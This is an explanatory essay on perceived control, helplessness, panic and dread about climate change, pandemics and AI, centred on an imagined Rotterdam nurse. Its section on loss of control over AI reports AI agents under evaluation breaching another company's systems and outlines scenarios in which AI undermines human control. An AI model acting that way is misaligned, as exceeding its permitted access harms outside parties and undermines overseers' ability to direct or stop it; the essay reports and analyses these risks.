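# Loss of Control and Existential Dread about Climate Change, Pandemics and Artificial Intelligence

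## What is meant by loss of control and existential dread?

Loss of control is a common explanation for the dread that many people feel about climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). The idea is that people dread these threats because humans seem to have lost control of events, and that the dread makes the threats look larger. This explanation draws on a field of psychology, about sixty years old, that studies what people believe their own actions can achieve. AI researchers use "loss of control" differently, to mean a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, whether or not they feel in control.

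An imaginary nurse in Rotterdam worries about climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Much of the city lies below sea level, behind dikes and a storm surge barrier that other people operate. She worked in a hospital through COVID-19 and expects another pandemic. In September 2026 she read that a developer's AI agents had broken into another company's systems during testing. She sleeps badly, and when friends ask why, she says that everything is out of control.

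A person who speaks of a loss of control could mean that nothing she does makes any difference, that governments are failing to act, that she has no idea what is coming, or that engineers have lost control of their machines. Some of these claims may be true while others are false, so they need different names.

### Control, real and perceived

Objective control is the degree to which an action changes the chance of an outcome. Psychologists measure it with a quantity called ΔP ("delta P"):

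ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

Suppose the nurse wakes in time for an early shift on 90% of mornings when she sets an alarm and 10% of mornings when she doesn't. Her control over waking in time is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. On the way to work, she presses the button at a pedestrian crossing whose lights run on a fixed timer. The light turns green within half a minute on 50% of days, whether or not she presses the button, so her control over the light is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

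In *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015) describe ΔP as ranging from +1 for complete control, through 0 for no control, to −1 for an action that always prevents the outcome. People usually want to prevent hazards. If a vaccine cut the chance of severe illness from 0.10 to 0.02, its ΔP would be −0.08 for falling ill and +0.08 for staying well. Both values represent the same amount of control.

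The formula leaves out time and expense. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* defines a controllable environment more broadly, as one where available actions lead to desired outcomes quickly, reliably and cheaply enough. A sea wall that takes forty years to build may have a high ΔP and still be of little use to someone who fears a flood next winter.

Perceived control is a person's belief that their own actions can change an outcome, whether or not they can. Laboratory experiments can easily separate this belief from actual control. Msetfi and colleagues asked people to make a computer ping by pressing the space bar, over 40 trials. The ping came with a probability of 0.75 in one condition and 0.25 in another, whether or not they pressed, so they had no actual control in either. In earlier experiments with this design, people typically felt more in control when the outcome came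 often, an effect that psychologists call the illusion of control. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* suggests that people who claim control are often responding to accidental correlations between actions and outcomes, which sometimes occur in a short run of trials.

Mistakes of this kind could produce calm as well as alarm. Someone who has lived for decades in a country where things mostly go well may think that they, or their government, have more control than they do. This extrapolates a lot from pings on a computer, but it is a reason to look for psychological causes of both calm and alarm.

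Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, measured real and perceived control separately under stress. They gave healthy young adults unpleasant electric shocks and bursts of noise. Fifty participants could end each bout by finding the correct arrow key. For another 80 the keys did nothing, although the experimenters had told them otherwise. Yet 38 of those 80 (47.5%) reported a moderate or rising sense of control across the 45 trials. Eight of the 50 who had real control reported little of it throughout. These eight had mostly failed to find the control available to them, pressing the correct key only about a quarter of the time, so their low ratings were not plainly wrong.

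Findings like these depend on an experimenter who knows how much control there really is. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out that this is almost never known in the real world. Nobody can rerun a century of warming with and without a given policy and compare the results. To say that the nurse's sense of control is too low or too high, a critic needs an estimate of her actual control, and for climate change or AI that estimate will come from models and disputed judgments.

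### Control through other people

The nurse controls very little of what protects her. In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) sorted more than 100 terms for control, partly by who acts, by what means, and to what end. The psychologist Albert Bandura's website lists three possibilities for who acts: people may act alone, influence others who have the resources and knowledge to act for them, or pool their efforts and act together.

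Collective efficacy is the belief that a group, such as a country or humanity, can change an outcome by acting together. It can be high even when personal control is close to zero, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a treaty would raise the chance of avoiding some catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.9. The countries that could sign it have a combined ΔP of 0.4. If the nurse's vote and letters raise the chance of a treaty by one in ten million, and have no other effect, her own ΔP is 0.4 × 0.0000001, or four in a hundred million. She would be wrong to infer from her own lack of control that nobody has any. A survey that asks only whether people feel "in control" will not distinguish beliefs about personal control from beliefs about collective control.

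Proxy control is control that others, such as a government or a company, exercise on one's behalf. The storm surge barrier is an example. The nurse can't inspect its gates or audit its software, so she has to trust the people who run it. If she stops trusting them, she no longer feels protected, even though the barrier works as well as before. People who speak of "losing" control over a global threat may often have lost this sense of protection, since few of them ever had much personal control to lose.

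Predictability is how well an event can be foreseen, which is separate from whether anyone can change it. The nurse can look up next month's high tides to the minute, but she can't change them. A kitchen fire comes without warning, but an extinguisher may put it out. An event that is certain whatever the nurse does has a ΔP of 1 − 1 = 0. The crossing light also has a ΔP of zero, at 0.5 − 0.5. She has no control over either, but she can plan around the certain event.

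### Where the ideas came from

Infurna and Reich, in *Perceived Control*, credit the psychologist Julian Rotter with largely starting this research in 1966. Rotter's idea was locus of control, a person's general expectation about where the causes of events lie. People with an internal locus believe that their own behavior determines what happens to them, and people with an external locus believe that it mostly doesn't. Rotter's questionnaire, which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists among its measures of well-being, has 29 items, including six fillers, and each asks people to choose between two statements. For example, one item asks whether unhappy events are partly due to bad luck or whether people bring misfortune on themselves.

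According to UBC Sauder's *Internal-External Scale (I-E Scale)*, the external side covers both chance and the actions of other people. This is a drawback for studying global threats, because a person who thinks floods are a matter of luck could get the same score as one who thinks competent engineers have them under control, even though the two would probably not be equally worried.

Bandura contributed the concept of efficacy, the belief that one can produce a desired effect by acting. In *Exercise of Human Agency Through Collective Efficacy*, he argued that people who lack this belief have little incentive to act, and he extended the concept from individuals to groups. Later authors have tended to merge the concepts. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* treats locus of control and self-efficacy as names for one underlying phenomenon, the belief that one can influence events to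 gain rewards and avoid punishments. Alongside the questionnaires, researchers ran experiments on learned helplessness and its counterpart, learned controllability, to find out what happens to animals and people who cannot stop something unpleasant (*Learned helplessness and learned controllability*).

### Fear, anxiety, panic and dread

Fear is a response to a present, identifiable danger, such as water coming under the door. Anxiety concerns a danger that is possible, vague or still to come. Panic is acute fear with an urge to escape at once, and in crowds it means flight that disregards others. By this definition, a shopper who calmly buys three weeks of rice because a lockdown looks likely is not panicking, even if headlines call it panic buying.

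Existential dread is lasting apprehension that one's own future, or humanity's, may be destroyed or lose its meaning. It can persist for years, even when there is no immediate threat. The fear of destruction and the fear of lost meaning can occur separately. A nurse, for example, may fear that a pandemic will kill her family, or that everyone will survive but machines will do all the nursing and her skill and care will no longer be of use to anyone. Risk researchers use the related term "dread risk" for a statistical factor in surveys on which uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal hazards score high. This term describes how people rate hazards, and someone can rate a hazard that way without worrying about it.

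An experiment like Meier's records how people feel before and after a task in a single session. Dread about the climate can last for decades, so results from such an experiment don't necessarily apply to it.

### Loss of control over AI

RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reported that Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said humanity is "losing control" of the technology. This is a claim about the world. Whether it is true depends on machines and institutions, and Bengio's state of mind is not evidence for or against it.

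The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

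The word "anyone's" distinguishes this from the nurse's complaint. Her own ΔP over advanced AI was already close to zero before any system misbehaved. In this report, loss of control means that nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can still take a feasible action that would make much difference.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control more broadly than the February report does. It applies the term wherever people have no reliable way to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. If operators failed to stop a system for a day and then shut it down, the case would arguably meet the panel's definition for that day but not the February one. The panel was writing about a real case, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company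 that hosts AI models. The February report had judged that current systems showed only early signs of the relevant abilities. By September, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, was saying in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all come together outside the laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

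*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts it as loss of control when people passively cede control to AI, without any machine rebelling. People could then feel more in control while they are losing it. For example, a hospital might hand AI its scheduling, then its diagnoses, then its budget. Its managers may think the hospital is better run at every step, and notice only later that they can't take the decisions back.

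### The hypothesis and its rivals

The psychological explanation of dread is a chain of three links:

1. The threat lowers perceived control.
2. Low perceived control produces dread.
3. Dread raises the judged risk.

All three have to hold, in that order. A correlation between feeling powerless and feeling dread is weak support, because dread may lower a person's confidence. People may also have felt powerless already. If the nurse has always doubted that effort works, climate change did not cause her doubt. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* describes two tasks in which people could take costly actions to try to avert a bad outcome. Their starting beliefs about whether such actions succeed stayed much the same across both tasks and on two occasions, and were more optimistic in people with more positive moods.

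Low control may not trouble everyone equally. In three online experiments with European university samples, Msetfi and colleagues found that the effect of low perceived control on depression depended on how strongly people held collectivist values, which put the group's goals ahead of personal ones.

Fear of death is one of several other causes that could produce the same dread. To separate its effect from that of control, an experimenter could tell two groups that they face the same one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in the next pandemic, but tell only one group that this chance depends on their own precautions. That group should feel less dread than the other if control matters, and the same dread if only death matters. Dread of an AI future in which nobody dies would also be evidence that fear of death is not the whole explanation.

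Uncertainty is harder to separate from loss of control, because people often can't foresee the events they can't control. One way to distinguish them is to consider someone who knows what will happen but can't change it. If the nurse learned for certain that the sea would overtop the barrier in 2060 and that nothing could prevent it, relief at knowing would suggest that the dread came from uncertainty, while unchanged or deeper dread would suggest that it came from lack of control.

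The nurse might also be using "dread" to mean moral anger at oil companies, negligent officials or AI developers. To test this, the experimenter would keep the harm and its controllability fixed and vary who is to blame, for instance by describing the same outbreak as a natural spillover or as a leak from a careless laboratory. If distress rises with blame and comes with a stronger wish to punish than to escape, it looks like anger.

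The remaining rival explanation is that the nurse has read the evidence accurately and is about as worried as she should be. This is the most difficult one for the hypothesis, because whether a threat can be controlled is part of the evidence about its risk. A fire that nobody can put out is more dangerous than one that somebody can, so a sensible person who learns that a threat is uncontrollable will judge the risk to be higher, even without dread. Lowering people's sense of control over the threat itself therefore can't show whether their judgments are biased or sound. Researchers have to lower people's sense of control over something irrelevant, such as a rigged puzzle, and then ask about the climate. If estimates of climate risk go up, the feeling of lacking control has contributed to them. The same design can test the nurse's untroubled colleague. If an easy win at the puzzle lowers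 the estimates, some of that calm also has little to do with the climate.

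## How does losing control produce fear and panic?

Experiments on animals' loss of control over unpleasant events grew out of an accident in a dog laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. Two graduate students, Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, gave dogs 64 trials that paired a tone with an electric shock to the feet (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023, *From helplessness to controllability*). They later put the dogs in a shuttlebox, where an animal can end a shock by jumping over a low hurdle. Dogs usually learn to do this easily, but most of these dogs never did.

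Overmier and Martin Seligman, another student in the laboratory, left out the tone and got the same result. They guessed that the dogs had learned that their actions were useless, because nothing they did in the first stage could stop the shocks. Overmier and Seligman called this "learned helplessness", but the shocks might simply have hurt or exhausted the dogs.

### The yoked design

To separate these explanations, Seligman and Steven Maier compared three groups of dogs in 1967. Dogs in the escape group could end each shock by pressing a panel. The experimenters paired each dog in a second, "yoked" group with an escape dog, so that both dogs' shocks started together and stopped when the escape dog pressed the panel. The third group received no shocks.

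Suppose an escape dog presses the panel after six seconds, which ends the shock for both it and its yoked partner. For the escape dog, the chance that the shock stops is 1 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't, so its ΔP is 1. The partner's shock stops at the same moment whatever the partner does, so its ΔP is 0. Both dogs received the same amount of shock, so any later difference between the groups must have another cause.

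In the shuttlebox, the escape dogs learned to jump as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but the yoked dogs did not. Seligman and Maier also found that dogs that had first learned to escape shocks did not become helpless after later inescapable ones, an effect they called immunization.

Their original theory explained the yoked dogs' behavior by what they had learned. An animal in effect estimates its own ΔP. If the estimate is zero, the animal expects its actions to be useless in the future as well, so it has less reason to try. If it does try and succeeds, what it learned earlier makes it slower to notice that its action worked.

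Two findings were hard to explain if the animals had learned that they were generally powerless. The helplessness usually faded within two or three days, sooner than one would expect of such a general lesson. Animals that had received inescapable shocks also ate less, slept badly and avoided company, and their fears were stronger and took longer to fade. Learning to give up could explain why an animal failed to jump a hurdle, but not these other changes.

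### The reversal of the theory

Maier later looked for the cause in the brains of rats. Baratta and colleagues describe the current version of the experiment, in which each rat sits in a small box with a wheel in front of it and electrodes on its tail. One rat can end the shocks by turning its wheel, but its yoked partner's wheel has no effect.

Prolonged shock strongly activates the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that sends serotonin to much of the brain. This serotonin increases fear in the amygdala and suppresses escape in part of the periaqueductal gray, a region that helps to organize defensive behavior. Drugs that activated the nucleus produced the signs of helplessness without any shocks. Blocking its activity during inescapable shocks prevented these signs.

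The effect of control comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. When a rat has control, this region activates neurons that inhibit the serotonin cells. The brain regions that excite the nucleus do not explain the effect, because they were equally active whether or not a rat could end the shocks. The nucleus is also unlikely to detect on its own whether turning a wheel stops a shock, since it has only about 30,000 neurons in a rat and lacks the necessary information about touch and movement.

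Two experiments by Maier's group tested this directly. In one, the researchers temporarily switched off the medial prefrontal cortex in rats that could end the shocks. These rats turned the wheel as well as any others, but afterwards they behaved as if they had been helpless. In the other, the researchers activated the same region in rats that had no control over the shocks, and these rats later escaped from the shuttlebox normally. The rats were therefore protected when the brain circuit that normally responds to control was active, whether or not they had control.

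Maier and Seligman now think, contrary to their original view, that prolonged adversity is enough to produce passivity and heightened fear, and that detecting control protects an animal from both. Inescapable shock makes certain serotonin receptors in the dorsal raphe nucleus less sensitive. These receptors recover within days, which explains why helplessness is brief.

Rats that could control shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later. This protection also extends to other kinds of adversity. Control over shocks protected rats against the effects of losing a fight a week later, even though different experimenters staged the fight on another floor of the building.

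If the rat findings apply to people, something unpleasant creates fear and a sense of control reduces it. Low perceived control would then not produce dread by itself. The nurse in Rotterdam, for example, has no control over the phases of the moon, and she doesn't dread them. The lasting protection also suggests that someone may be calm about floods because they have had a long run of problems they could solve, so their calm may be weak evidence that the dikes are safe.

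This comparison has limits. Control did not protect female rats, although they turned the wheel as well as the males. They seemed to learn the response as a habit, through a circuit that doesn't engage the protective pathway. When the researchers blocked a dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females used a circuit that does engage it and gained the protection. Stress hormones also rose just as much in rats with control as in rats without it, so control does not make the whole experience less stressful. Finally, the rats had received the shocks, while the nurse dreads a flood that has not happened.

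### Evidence from people

In the early 1970s, psychologists began repeating these experiments on people, using loud noises and unsolvable anagrams. Unlike rats, people look for reasons. According to *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, their reactions depend on whether they blame themselves or their circumstances, whether they expect the cause to last, and whether they think it affects one part of life or all of it. If a climate summit fails, the nurse might blame a stubborn delegation or human nature. Blaming human nature gives her much more reason to feel helpless about pandemics and AI as well.

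Wang and Delgado (2021), in *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, tested whether people who have given up will start trying again. On each trial, 22 participants saw a colored shape that warned of an unpleasant high-pitched tone. They could press one button to try to avoid the tone, which lasted four seconds if they failed, or another to give up and hear it for two seconds. At first, trying never worked, and people increasingly gave up. When a new shape appeared for which trying sometimes worked, they went back to trying.

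Giving up was reasonable when trying always failed, because trying then doubled the length of the tone from 2 to 4 seconds. In the final phase, the first attempt always failed, but later attempts succeeded half the time. The average tone after these later attempts was 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 seconds, the same as after giving up. People still went back to trying. They may have valued control for its own sake, or they may have hoped to get better with practice, since the instructions said that success depended on the timing of the press.

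*Sense of control buffers against stress* (Fielder, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on whether control protects people against later stress. It comprised two online studies with 768 adults in total, whose main task was a game in which they pressed a key to stop a spinning wheel in the right place. The researchers varied how much control players felt by changing the wheel's speed, the size of the target and how quickly the wheel slowed down. In both studies, players who felt less in control also felt more stressed, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult players found the game and how often they won.

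That result is only a correlation. The second study tested for a causal effect in 295 people. About two thirds played an easily controlled version of the game, and the rest watched videos. Some participants then awaited a stressful social task that they believed they would have to perform, while others faced a milder task about recipes. On a slider scale, stress rose by 12.8 points in the game group and 20.6 points in the video group. When the researchers told participants that they would not have to do the task, stress fell by 20.0 points in the game group and 13.9 points in the video group.

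Participants rated the videos as pleasant and calming, and the two groups were about equally stressed just before the stressor, so it is unlikely that the videos had upset people or that the game had simply relaxed players more. But the players were also active, had a goal and won most of the time, and any of these might have helped them face the next task. The second study did not include a group playing a hard-to-control version of the game, which would have been a closer comparison. The experiment is good evidence that successful action can reduce later stress, but weaker evidence that control is the reason.

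People also differ in how much control they feel they have before an experiment begins. *The Role of Perceived Control in the Stress–Anxiety Pathway* describes a study of 225 adults randomly assigned to a high-stress or low-stress condition. Those with more perceived control reported less stress and anxiety, but only in the high-stress condition. This is roughly what the revised theory would predict, since a sense of control can reduce fear only when people are afraid.

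### Control and predictability

The yoked design doesn't separate control from predictability, which matters a great deal for global threats. A dog that ends a shock by pressing a panel also knows when the shock will end, while its partner does not. Gregor (2009), in *Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control Over Anxiety-Related Events*, points out that nobody can control an event without also being able to predict it to some extent. Some of the benefit of control may therefore come from knowing what will happen. Researchers have since developed procedures that give both groups the same information.

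In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), Archy de Berker and colleagues instead took control away from everyone and varied only the uncertainty. In their experiment, 45 volunteers played a computer game in which they guessed whether a snake was hiding under a rock. If there was a snake, the volunteer received a painful electric shock on the hand, even if the guess was right. The volunteers could learn to predict the shocks but could not prevent them.

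One simple measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when the chance of a shock is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and 0 when a shock is certain. The volunteers' stress was also highest when the chance of a shock was about 50%, and lower when a shock was almost certain. Measurements of their pupils and sweat showed this pattern, as did their own reports.

The volunteers had no control at any point, so lack of control can't explain the difference. Uncertainty must be able to raise stress by itself. The volunteers whose stress followed the uncertainty most closely were better at predicting the snakes, which suggests that stress can be useful to someone learning about a changing environment.

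But people can brace for a brief shock to the hand and get over it, unlike the loss of a city. So we can't infer from the experiment whether the nurse would feel any relief at learning for certain that the sea would overtop the barrier.

### Panic attacks in the laboratory

A panic attack is a sudden surge of intense fear, with symptoms such as a pounding heart and shortness of breath. Gregor cites survey estimates that about one person in five has an unexpected attack at some point in life. People with panic disorder have repeated attacks and worry about the next one.

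Researchers can provoke panic attacks by having people breathe air with extra carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation. Most patients with panic disorder then have a full attack, while healthy people rarely do, according to *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation*. *Effects of Attentional Focus on Emotional Responding to a Biological Challenge* (Trakowski, 1996) cites a comparison in which a strong dose caused panic in 72% of patients and 4% of healthy people.

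Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow (1989) used this method to test whether a belief in control could prevent panic. They asked 20 patients with panic disorder to breathe air with 5.5% carbon dioxide for 15 minutes. The experimenters told the patients that when a light was on, they could reduce the carbon dioxide by turning a dial attached to the chair, but that they should do so only if they really needed to. The light stayed on throughout for ten patients and never came on for the other ten. The dial actually did nothing, and everyone breathed the same mixture.

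Eight of the ten patients without the light reported a panic attack, compared with two of the ten who thought they had control. The patients without the light also had more symptoms, rated them as more intense and had more catastrophic thoughts. Since the gas was the same for both groups, the belief in control alone seems to have made the difference.

The result is striking, but the experiment was very small. If the light had no effect, randomly dividing the same patients into two groups would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. If one patient in each group had reacted differently, so that seven panicked in one group and three in the other, that figure would have been about 18%.

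Researchers at West Virginia University carried out three related experiments on people without panic disorder. They used a stronger mixture, with 20% carbon dioxide, and gave some participants the ability to stop the gas:

- In *The role of offset control in anxious responding* (1998), 30 people with a strong fear of suffocation breathed the gas eight times. Those who could not stop it reported more anxiety and more intense panic.
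- Zvolensky and colleagues (1999), in *The effects of offset control over 20% carbon-dioxide-enriched air on anxious responding*, gave control to some of their 30 participants and took it away from others partway through. By Gregor's account, those who lacked or lost control were more anxious than those who had or gained it.
- *Offset Control During Recurrent 20% Carbon Dioxide-Enriched Air Induction* (2001) used a yoked design with 96 people. Lack of control increased distress only among people high in anxiety sensitivity, which is a tendency to fear the bodily sensations of anxiety. The others felt about the same with or without control.

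The 1999 experiment comes closest to studying the loss of control rather than its absence. Gregor does not suggest that losing control was worse than never having had it, although people discussing global threats often assume it is.

In all three experiments, control changed what people reported but not how strongly their bodies reacted. Similarly, rats with control had the same rise in stress hormones as rats without it. Control may affect how people interpret a racing heart more than it affects their heart rate. Alternatively, people who have control may feel they ought to report less fear.

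A study with caffeine also suggests that control matters mainly to people who fear their own sensations. In *Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control on Emotional Responding*, Telch, Silverman and Schmidt (1996) gave 72 students about as much caffeine as four cups of coffee contain. Half also received a pill they believed was an antidote. Among students with high anxiety sensitivity, those with the pill scored 13.9 on a scale of negative emotion from 10 to 50, and those without it scored 17.6. Among students with low anxiety sensitivity, the scores were 11.9 and 12.1. Nobody took the pill, so the benefit came from having the option. However, the difference in the pill's effect between the two groups was not statistically significant. Only three students had a panic attack, and two of them had the pill.

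The most direct challenge to the 1989 result is *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation*, in which 37 patients with panic disorder and 16 healthy people breathed carbon dioxide after receiving one of three sets of instructions. The first explained how to reduce the gas with a dial, which worked in this study, the second offered reassurance about safety, and the third gave only basic information. The patients panicked at similar rates in all three conditions. The people who judged whether a patient had panicked did not know which instructions the patient had received, which is important because the outcome is partly a matter of judgment. But each condition had only about a dozen patients, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

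Gregor's own, larger experiment measured how much control 229 people thought they had over anxiety-related events, and then provoked bodily sensations in them. Their answers did not predict who would have panic symptoms, but their anxiety sensitivity did. This suggests that a questionnaire about control may be a poor guide to who will panic. The result is compatible with the dial experiment, because a general belief about coping with anxiety is different from being told that a dial can turn down the gas.

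The presence of other people can also reduce fear. Trakowski describes an experiment in which some patients met a "doctor" in a laboratory coat before breathing carbon dioxide, while others heard that the doctor had left for an emergency. Patients without the doctor were more afraid and more likely to panic. In a similar experiment, patients felt less distress when someone they considered safe was with them. In both experiments, the calmer patients had somebody else who might step in, though they had no more control over the gas themselves. This is a small-scale version of the proxy control that the nurse gets from the people who run the storm surge barrier.

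Measurement is also a problem because fear of losing control is a recognized symptom of a panic attack. People who report panic will therefore often report feeling out of control, and they may mean control over themselves. *Disorder Relevant or Disorder Specific* (2025) compared 31 people with panic disorder, 36 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 33 healthy people. Both patient groups feared losing control more than the healthy people did, and the panic group especially feared losing control of bodily sensations. Someone can have this fear without any view on whether governments are losing control of the climate.

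Together, the experiments make it likely that a sense of control can reduce panic in people who are already prone to it. They provide much weaker evidence that taking control away will make an ordinary person panic.

### How fear changes as a threat approaches

Whether people feel anxiety or fear and panic depends partly on how close the danger is. According to Gregor, anxiety about an approaching danger can last for hours, while fear and panic typically last ten minutes or less. Anxiety also involves more elaborate thought, while panic involves stronger bodily changes and very simple thoughts about getting away.

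Animals go through a similar sequence, which the psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester described in the 1980s. A rat that has to look for food in a dangerous area eats fewer, larger meals to spend less time exposed. If it notices a predator at a distance, it freezes. When the predator is about to strike, the rat suddenly flees or fights, and this last stage looks most like panic.

Dean Mobbs and colleagues found something comparable in people in *When Fear Is Near* (2007). They scanned volunteers' brains while the volunteers were chased through a maze by a virtual predator. If it caught them, they could receive an electric shock. While the predator was far away, activity was greater in parts of the prefrontal cortex. As it came closer, activity shifted toward the periaqueductal gray, the region where serotonin suppresses escape in helpless rats.

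Uncontrollable shock complicates the idea that losing control leads to panic, because it makes rats more fearful but also less likely to run. Someone who panics is desperate to escape, whereas a helpless animal has stopped trying. A lack of control could therefore lead to either panic or helplessness, and which one may depend on whether there still seems to be a way out.

### Panic in crowds

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli studied people in disasters. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), he found that they were likely to flee in panic when they thought they might become trapped, felt powerless to deal with the threat, and felt they had nobody to depend on but themselves.

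People are more likely to panic when an exit seems to be closing than when they are certain they are trapped. Miners behind a rockfall or the crew of a sunken submarine have no reason to run and generally don't panic. Powerlessness, the condition closest to a loss of control, is only part of the explanation. A crowd that feels powerless may still behave well if its members can see a way out or trust one another.

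All three conditions rarely occur together, and disaster researchers have found that panic is rare. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke looked back on about five decades of research on floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and other disasters. People were often terrified, but they usually acted sensibly and helped one another, including strangers. Clarke found the same in accounts of the evacuation of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001.

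Events that journalists call stampedes often involve less panic than the word suggests. Eleven people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979. The sociologist Norris Johnson examined witness statements in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"* (1987) and found many cases of people trying to help those around them. People at the back of a dense crowd can press forward without knowing that anyone in front is in danger, so a high death toll is poor evidence that people panicked.

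This research is limited because it relies heavily on survivors, who may not want to admit that they pushed past someone, and it lacks accounts from people who died. The findings also depend on how panic is defined. Running from a burning building is sensible, and it would count as panic only if people ignored others or safer ways out. A broader definition that included every terrified person would make panic seem common.

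### Officials and the fear of losing control

Officials often expect the public to panic, although it rarely does. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Caron Chess argued that people in authority may fear that the public will panic, may cause panic through their own actions, and may panic themselves. In each case, they may fear losing control over the public more than they fear the disaster.

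After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, reports of looting and violence spread, and the mayor ordered police officers to leave search and rescue work and restore order. Many of the worst reports later proved false or exaggerated. A belief that the public had become dangerous could explain why officials put order ahead of rescue while people were still waiting for help.

The idea of elite panic is useful, but it can stretch the word "panic" too far. An official who delays a warning or sends in troops is not usually fleeing from anything, and "mistaken fear of the public" would often be more accurate. Such decisions can also result from bad information, or from the real risk that an evacuation will kill people on crowded roads. To show that officials acted out of a fear of losing control, a researcher would need evidence of what they believed at the time, as well as evidence that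 they were wrong.

Officials who expect panic can help create the conditions for it. If they hide how serious a danger is and people find out, those people may stop trusting the authorities and conclude that they are on their own, which is one of Quarantelli's conditions for panic. Losing that trust would also deprive them of proxy control when they most needed it.

### Why slow threats bring dread

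Slow or abstract threats rarely meet the conditions for panic. When the nurse reads a projection of sea levels in 2100, there is nothing in the room to run from and no exit about to close. If she worries about advanced AI, it isn't clear where she could go to get away from it. The sudden burst of activity that helps an animal escape a predator would not help her.

Panic also ends quickly, because the danger passes or the person gets away. But the nurse can't escape the threat or check that it has gone, and new information may renew her worry before it has faded. If she also doubts that anyone is in control, she lacks one of the things that could have reduced her fear. It is reasonable to expect lasting apprehension under these conditions, although none of the experiments described here went on long enough to observe it. The helplessness experiments suggest that she might instead stop reacting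 and give up.

A slow threat can still cause panic when part of it arrives suddenly. Suppose the barrier fails one night and the nurse is driving out of Rotterdam with water rising on both sides of the road. The traffic has stopped, the next bridge is still open, and nobody answers the emergency number. She could still get away, but perhaps not for much longer, and she is alone. The climate change she has dreaded for years could now make her panic.

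## How do expectations of stability shape reactions to risk?

Suppose a winter storm pushes the sea higher against the Rotterdam barrier than ever before. The news alarms a nurse, but a colleague on her ward reads the same report and goes back to work. Even if they trust the engineers equally and have equally little control over the sea, they could react differently because they expect different amounts of change.

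Expected volatility is how often a person expects the rules of their environment to change. The colleague thinks that the pattern of North Sea storms changes about once a century, which gives a 1% chance in any year that it has just changed. The nurse thinks it changes about once every five years, which gives a 20% chance. Suppose also that a surge this high is ten times likelier if the pattern has changed. By Bayes' rule, each of them should multiply their odds by ten:

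- The colleague's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.
- The nurse's odds go from 20:80 to 200:80, a probability of 200/280, or about 71%.

The colleague now takes the idea of a change nine times more seriously than before but still thinks the old pattern probably holds, while the nurse thinks it probably doesn't. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Who is closer to the truth depends on how often storm patterns change, which neither can judge from their feelings.

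Expected volatility is also separate from perceived control. An emergency doctor may expect every shift to bring something new and still feel able to handle it, and a prisoner may feel powerless while expecting nothing to change.

### Anxiety and the expectation of change

Stress that people can't control might make them expect more change. In *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023) looked for this link among 427 online participants from 47 countries in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19.

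In the main task, participants repeatedly chose one of three columns, each showing a landscape, an animal and a means of transport. One of the nine pictures, such as a cat, was the hidden target. The column containing it gave a reward 80% of the time, and the other columns 20% of the time. The target changed without warning every 20 to 30 trials. Participants knew the odds and that the target would change, but not when.

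A player who has correctly settled on the cat will still lose one time in five, and must then decide whether she was unlucky or the target has changed. If the target changes about every 25 trials, the chance of a change on any one trial is 4%. For a player who was sure of the cat until then, a single loss raises that chance to roughly (0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2), or 14%, so she should stick with the cat. A player who expects a change on 20% of trials would put the chance at 50% after the same loss, and might well give up on the cat.

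Participants abandoned the right picture after about a third of these misleading losses. Those who reported more uncontrollable stress did so more often, as did those who felt more anxious at the time. Both associations held after correction for the number of tests. Anxiety statistically accounted for 70% of the link between uncontrollable stress and these errors, although the confidence interval ran from 9% to well over 100%. More anxious people also seemed to expect the target to change more often, judging by a model fitted to each person's choices.

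The proposed explanation is therefore that uncontrollable stress makes people anxious, anxiety makes them expect too much change, and this expectation leads them to abandon good choices too soon. In an easier version of the task, the researchers announced each change, and neither stress nor anxiety affected learning. This suggests that stressed and anxious participants had trouble telling a change from bad luck, not trouble learning in general.

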